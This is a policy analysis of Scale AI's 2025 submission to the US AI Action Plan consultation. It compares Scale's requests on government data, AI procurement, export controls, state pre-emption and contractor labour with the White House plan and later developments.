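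Scale's case for urgency depends on the claim that China's government is ahead. Wang supported it in April 2025 with two figures.

Wang's first claim was that China spends "billions per year on AI ready data alone". The figure came from Scale's own analysis of public materials, which Wang did not list. He also did not explain the method or give an American total for comparison. Scale AI's 2023 framework had said that leading commercial companies also spend billions a year on getting their data right. If much of that money comes from American companies, the United States might spend at least as much as China. China's government does appear to have an organised policy. Wang cited subsidies and seven planned data-labelling centres, but these are better evidence of Chinese ambition than of an American shortfall.

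The second figure was 81 contracts between the People's Liberation Army and language-model companies in the first half of 2024. Wang's footnote cites a *South China Morning Post* article on AI adoption, and its web address contains the words "public sector", which covers many more Chinese buyers than the army. The 81 contracts may therefore include civilian ones. Wang didn't give their value or an American figure for the same six months.

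Even an accurate count of contracts would be hard to interpret. Scale's $500 million agreement with the Pentagon could count as one contract, or as dozens if you count each order placed under it. Neither figure shows that the US government was behind in April 2025.

The American military has also used AI heavily since then. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 war with Iran. This makes a general claim that Washington has failed to adopt AI hard to defend, though it does not show how civilian agencies compare with Chinese ones.

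### Data and adoption in the Action Plan

The plan's data section, "Build World-Class Scientific Datasets", is mostly about research, and the White House did not ask for AI-ready data at every agency. In the text AGORA reproduces, the White House wanted recommendations on minimum quality standards for biological, chemical, physical and other scientific data used to train models. It also wanted federally funded researchers to disclose the non-sensitive datasets their AI models use, and proposed exploring a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal land.

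Some of the section goes beyond science. The White House called for regulations to make federal data easier for statistical agencies to use while protecting confidential records. It also wanted the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department to set up secure computing environments where AI could work with restricted data. Neither step would create a central store of all government data or require that data to be converted.

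The Data Foundation, a group that promotes better use of government data, welcomed these measures. It also pointed out that agencies' existing chief data officers had been building the necessary expertise and would need resources to deliver results alongside the new chief AI officers.

The plan is closer to Scale's position on adoption. The White House wanted agencies to ensure, "to the maximum extent practicable", that all employees who could benefit from frontier language models had access to them and training in their use. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's central purchasing, would run a "procurement toolbox" from which any agency could choose among several models. Agencies would also share examples of how they had used AI.

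The White House asked for a list of Defense Department tasks to automate first. Once the department had automated one successfully, it was to try to make the change permanent as quickly as practicable. This addresses Wang's complaint about endless pilots, but omits his one-year deadline and his requirement for every agency. The White House also told defence and intelligence officials to keep comparing American adoption of AI with that of competitors and adversaries. Scale would have needed that comparison to support its claim about China.

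### What the government has done since

GSA now runs USAi, a secure AI platform for federal employees. In March 2026, GSA announced that it would work with NIST on clearer ways to test AI before agencies use it.

Agencies have been slower to learn from one another's purchases. In April 2026, GAO reported on 13 AI acquisitions at the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and at GSA. It found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases. GSA had built an online repository for sharing such lessons, but officials at all four agencies said they were not prepared to contribute because their policies did not require them to collect any. GAO warned that agencies were missing chances to reuse good contract terms on data rights and testing. All four agreed to change their policies.

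The administration addressed AI-ready data again in the legislative framework it released on March 20, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a set of proposals to Congress in seven policy areas, so the framework does not require any agency to convert its records.

Scale AI narrowed its request in its response to OSTP on science. It asked for dedicated funding to build and maintain AI-ready datasets, so that researchers wouldn't have to find the money elsewhere in their budgets. It also asked for clearer rules on combining public and private data and for wider use of flexible contracts. This is a better proposal than converting all federal data, because it pays for upkeep and ties the data to research that people want to do.

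### Privacy, errors and dependence on vendors

Critics can reasonably object that pooled data and faster purchasing would make mistakes larger and harder to reverse. Someone who broke into a national data reserve could steal records from many agencies at once. Officials could also use information in ways the people who supplied it never expected, such as searching health records during an immigration investigation.

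The government can get most of the benefit without pooling its data. Agencies could keep their own records, describe them in a common format and let approved systems query them for approved purposes. The secure computing environments in the Action Plan and Omaar's privacy tools both fit this approach. It would be slower than using a single database, and a badly designed query could still reveal private details, but one break-in would expose much less data.

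How errors should be handled depends on the job. An agency can start using an agent early if it only drafts replies to permit applications and an employee reads every draft, but an agent that refuses applications needs much stronger evidence that it is reliable, and people need a way to appeal. Human review can also fail, because people tend to trust a system that is usually right. Scale's e-book lists this "automation bias" among the risks of using AI in military planning. Reviewers therefore need enough time to disagree with the system, and managers should check how often they do.

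Faster purchasing is hardest to defend when it removes competition. In August 2026 the Pentagon arranged up to $244 million of work for Palantir without competitive bids. Defence agencies received a memo telling them to find uses for the company's software, but it did not mention the justifications that such purchases require, according to Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*. Scale's agreement also lets units place orders without a new competition. This saves time at first, but after repeated orders a unit may depend on Scale's software and have little power to negotiate the price.

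Omaar suggested that the White House budget office write voluntary standard contract terms for AI, so that agencies and vendors would not have to negotiate basic definitions each time. This would help start-ups that are new to federal contracting, whereas an agreement like Scale's mainly helps the company that already holds it.

An agency's choice of supplier can have lasting effects. In *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a Scale blog post from November 2026, Mohamed argues that agencies can replace a model every few months, but how much of the surrounding system they build or buy sets their course for years. An agency that buys quickly should therefore make sure it owns its cleaned records, labels and documentation, in a format that other companies can use. Before it renews the contract, it could also have a second company rebuild a small part of the system from those files. A failure would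 show the agency how dependent it is on its supplier while it can still negotiate.

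## Export controls, sales abroad and regulation

A foreign government that buys American AI depends on both its supplier and the US government, which decides what the supplier may export. Scale AI asked for stricter enforcement of export controls and broader foreign access to American AI. It did not explain what should happen when these goals conflict.

### Reviewing controls before adding more

Under "Protect", Scale AI asked for a review before any new export controls. Such a review could help show whether Chinese laboratories are getting American chips by evading the existing rules or by buying chips that the rules allow. If a laboratory buys banned chips through a shell company in a third country, the rule is adequate and the government needs more investigators. More investigators would not stop a laboratory from buying chips that the rules allow.

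The rules allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China, where it went on sale in 2024. Anthropic (2025) told OSTP that the H20 was worse than the H100 for a model's initial training but excelled at generating text. Developers need a lot of generated text for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting feedback. Anthropic wanted the administration to close this gap in the rules. Scale's proposal would have required officials to finish their review first, but it set no deadline, and Nvidia could have kept selling the chip in the meantime.

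Most respondents who wrote about export controls were closer to Anthropic's position. IFP counted 194 recommendations on the subject, most of them for stronger or more effective controls. Respondents wanted a bigger budget for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers the controls. They also suggested chips that reveal their location and identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Scale agreed with the majority about enforcement, but its request for a review was more cautious.

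Google and IBM worried more about the burden on American companies. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) criticised the Biden administration's export rules for placing "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. It also wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security to have enough money and to use AI to catch smugglers. IBM (2025) wanted controls on hardware but not on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run the model. It suggested limiting how many chips a country could run together in one data centre or region.

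### What full access would mean for Qatar

Scale argued under "Promote" that the United States had spent years protecting its technology but had put too little effort into getting allies to use it. It proposed full access to American technology for countries choosing between American and Chinese technology. In his April testimony, Wang called these countries "AI geopolitical swing states" and compared their choice to the one over 5G mobile networks. He blamed China's success in 5G on weak American promotion. The comparison isn't very good, because the United States had much less of its own technology to promote in 5G than it does in AI. Huawei's main Western rivals in 5G equipment were Ericsson and Nokia, which are Swedish and Finnish.

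In a December 2025 response to the Commerce Department, Scale AI described its work for Qatar, a customer, on "tens of different use cases" in public services, using data that Qatar produces and stores itself. Scale was also helping Oman with a national language model. On March 3, 2025, twelve days before the consultation closed, it announced a partnership with Inception, part of the Emirati AI group G42, according to Scale AI's *Company Updates & Technology Articles*. Scale therefore had a commercial interest in Gulf countries' access to American technology.

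When Scale wrote its submission, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 governed exports of American AI chips. The rule sorted countries into tiers with different restrictions, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Qatar was in the middle tier, where a buyer seeking chips to run the country's new services could order just under 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a review. Ten buyers ordering 1,600 each could therefore import 16,000 chips without the US government checking the buyers.

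Anthropic considered these small orders a smuggling risk and wanted a lower limit. It also wanted any country at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. The country would have to match American export controls, take measures against smuggling to China and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

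Scale did not say whether full access means that Qatar can buy as many chips as it likes, which would leave no room for Anthropic's conditions. If Qatar has to accept those conditions first, its access isn't full, and a Chinese supplier with fewer conditions might look more attractive. The conflict is mostly about chips and powerful models, since software that helps people renew their permits would be much less useful to the Chinese military than 50,000 chips. Washington could give Qatar generous access to applications while being careful about hardware.

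OpenAI's proposal dealt with the conflict more directly. Lehane wanted to keep three tiers but move more countries into the top one, where the government would remove national caps on computing power. To qualify, a country would have to commit to "democratic AI principles" and present little risk of passing chips to China. Countries with a record of letting chips through would face stricter security rules until they improved, and China would remain under strict controls. This would give Qatar a way to earn better access, although a monarchy might find it awkward to commit to democratic principles.

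### Exporting complete AI systems

In its Action Plan, the White House backed exports of the whole American AI "stack", from chips to applications, according to LexBlog's *White House AI Action Plan Seeks to Establish Dominance, Boost Innovation* (2025). It also pushed the Commerce Department to impose stricter controls on chip technology, catch more illegal shipments, and use "carrots and sticks" to get allies to adopt similar controls. It did not require a general review before the new controls.

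On the day the plan came out, President Trump also signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program, one of three AI orders described in Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Under the program, groups of companies propose complete AI systems for particular countries or regions. The commerce secretary consults the State, Defense and Energy departments and OSTP, then chooses "priority" packages. Those selected get priority access to federal financing and other help, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

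When the Commerce Department asked for comments on the programme, Scale defined the stack as compute, data, models and applications. It wanted the government to treat models and applications as separate parts, so that a country could combine an American application with whichever American model suited the task. In *Setting the Global AI Standard* (2025), a summary of its response, Scale complained that investment and policy were "skewed towards constructing data centers". Scale sells data preparation and applications, so it would benefit from more government attention to those parts.

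Scale AI also asked for loose rules on who could join a group. Members could change from project to project, several American groups could compete for the same contract, and local partners could supply data. Scale thought diplomacy would help more than money, because American companies often pay for the first stage of a project themselves. It wanted the State and Commerce departments to promote American suppliers to foreign governments.

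This advice suits a company whose largest investor is Meta better than a start-up that can't afford to work unpaid. It also fits poorly with Wang's complaint in April that China heavily subsidised its technology exports. Scale did not discuss how to keep exported chips from reaching China, so it left the conflict between "Protect" and "Promote" unresolved.

By August 27, 2026, the date of the Wilson Center's audit, the programme had received 78 applications, but the government had still not named any priority packages.

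Chip policy has since changed several times. In May 2025 the administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Winston & Strawn's *US Asks for Input to Shape Global AI Strategy* (2025). It had restricted the H20 in April but allowed sales again in the summer, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case. The resulting policy is nearly the opposite of what Anthropic had asked for, and it looks more like bargaining than the orderly review that Scale wanted.

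Export controls may also apply to the models themselves. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the threat of immediate export controls backed the voluntary review scheme of June 2026. A country that had built public services on an American model might therefore be unable to get the next version. Scale's advice to design applications that work with any model would help only if the US government had not restricted the alternatives too.

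### Rules for uses, and one federal standard

Under "Innovate", Scale asked for room to innovate within "proper guardrails", a request almost any respondent could have agreed with. Wang was more specific in April, when he asked Congress for rules based on sectors and uses, a search for gaps in existing law, and a single federal standard.

Wang explained the first of these by comparing AI to a laptop. People can use a laptop for research or for hacking, and the government punishes the hacking without regulating the laptop. Similarly, if a bank's AI system illegally turned down loan applicants, regulators would act against the bank under lending law, and nobody would need a licence to build the model. IBM made nearly the same argument about tools in its submission, and Google also wanted rules for particular applications that built on existing rules.

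The analogy works less well for models with dangerous abilities. Governments control explosives before anyone misuses them, and a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon is more like an explosive than a laptop. Scale moved some way towards this view in May 2026, when it called for systematic testing of frontier models before release.

Anthropic had already taken that view in March 2025, saying that if there was evidence of critical national-security risks, the government should require developers to test for them. OpenAI wanted its partnership with the government to be voluntary. IBM opposed mandatory outside audits and preferred voluntary self-assessments, along with rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI and what data trained it. Mandatory audits could have brought Scale a lot of business.

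Wang's second request was for the administration and Congress to look for harms that existing law doesn't cover and fill the gaps. The White House's plan instead told OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. In the resulting notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Seeks Industry Input on Laws and Rules*, OSTP was particularly interested in rules "incompatible with how AI systems function". Companies can easily name rules that hinder them, but they have little reason to report the lack of a rule that would protect their customers.

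To justify a single federal standard, Wang pointed out that state legislators had introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2024, with inconsistent definitions and ways of proving compliance. That figure overstates the problem because many bills never pass. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, also noted that not all of the nearly 800 bills introduced by March 2025 placed requirements on private companies. But even a few conflicting laws could be expensive for a company that operates in every state.

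Wang did not use the word "pre-emption", which means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. Without pre-emption, a federal standard would add to state rules rather than replace them. OpenAI, Google and IBM explicitly asked for it. Lehane wanted it to cover state rules on frontier model security for companies in OpenAI's proposed partnership. Just Security's comparison of the submissions did not list Anthropic among the supporters.

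The White House did not go as far in the plan. In the text on AGORA, it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, but not to interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. It did not define which laws were prudent and which would count against a state. Companies would still have to obey every state's rules, and states could lose federal money because of those rules.

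In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Even if the department wins, a court can only strike down the law being challenged, which would leave the state's companies with no rule rather than one shared by all states. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that pre-emption requires an act of Congress.

### Scale's contractors and the workforce request

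Scale's March summary compared the skills needed to train, fine-tune and evaluate AI systems with coding in the 1990s, and asked government and business to help Americans learn them. In April, Wang also called for policies "flexible enough to enable this new kind of work to thrive", but did not name any. One obvious possibility is the law on who counts as an employee, because Scale relies on a large marketplace of people who do data work, and employees have rights to a minimum wage and overtime that contractors do not.

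Scale was in several disputes over this work at the time. Two former workers sued in December 2024 and January 2025, alleging unpaid wages and misclassification, according to PrivacyTools' copy of a Wikipedia article. Several contractors also sued, alleging psychological harm from violent material and content about child abuse. When Scale sent its submission, the US Labor Department was investigating whether the company complied with federal wage law. The department dropped the inquiry in May 2025.

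The inquiry is relevant to Wang's request because looser rules on contractors could have reduced Scale's legal risk. It doesn't prove that he made the request for this reason, or that Scale broke the law. The inquiry is less relevant to the submission, because Scale's summary mentions only skills.

The White House agreed about skills, making AI training a priority for education and workforce funding, asking the Treasury to clarify when employers could pay for such training tax-free, and supporting retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. Most of this would help people who use AI or compete with it, and only some would help the people who train it. The plan's workforce section includes no changes to the rules on contractors.

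### Energy and copyright

Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) found five common themes in the industry's submissions: balanced export controls, pre-emption, research funding, permissive copyright rules and more infrastructure. Of these, Scale's summary covers only export controls. The full submission may have covered others, but Scale evidently did not think them important enough to summarize.

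Energy was a major concern for the companies that train the largest models. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and wanted the US to build 50 gigawatts of new capacity for AI by then. Google called a possible shortage of new energy the main near-term constraint on AI infrastructure. Lehane proposed a National Transmission Highway Act to speed up the building of power lines, which can take ten years or more, as well as fibre connections and gas pipelines. Scale left energy out of its submission, possibly because its customers need the electricity much more directly than it does.

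On copyright, OpenAI and Google argued that AI training should be covered by "fair use", the legal doctrine that allows some uses of protected work without permission. Lehane warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use everything and American ones could not. IBM wanted the government to defend fair use abroad. According to IAPP, the newspaper chain Alden Global Capital and members of Hollywood opposed OpenAI and Google, and said the companies could afford to pay for licences.

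Scale has a good reason to keep quiet about this dispute because it has interests on both sides. Its biggest customers wanted free access to published work, but if the courts restricted that access, those customers might pay Scale for more original data.

### How closely the plan reflects Scale's requests

Scale's July claim of a close match with the plan is most accurate for exports. The White House wanted to sell more American AI abroad, enforce chip controls better and train more people in AI skills, as Scale had asked in March. But it also sought new chip controls without the review Scale had advised doing first. On state regulation, the White House shared Wang's dislike of conflicting laws but did not propose the single standard he wanted. It also looked for rules to remove, whereas Wang had wanted it to look for gaps to fill. Wang made both of those requests in April, after the submission,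 so they don't show how well the plan matched it.

In the same July post, Scale AI praised data-centre expansion under "Innovate", although its March summary doesn't mention data centres. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic also wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, but it still called for strict export controls.
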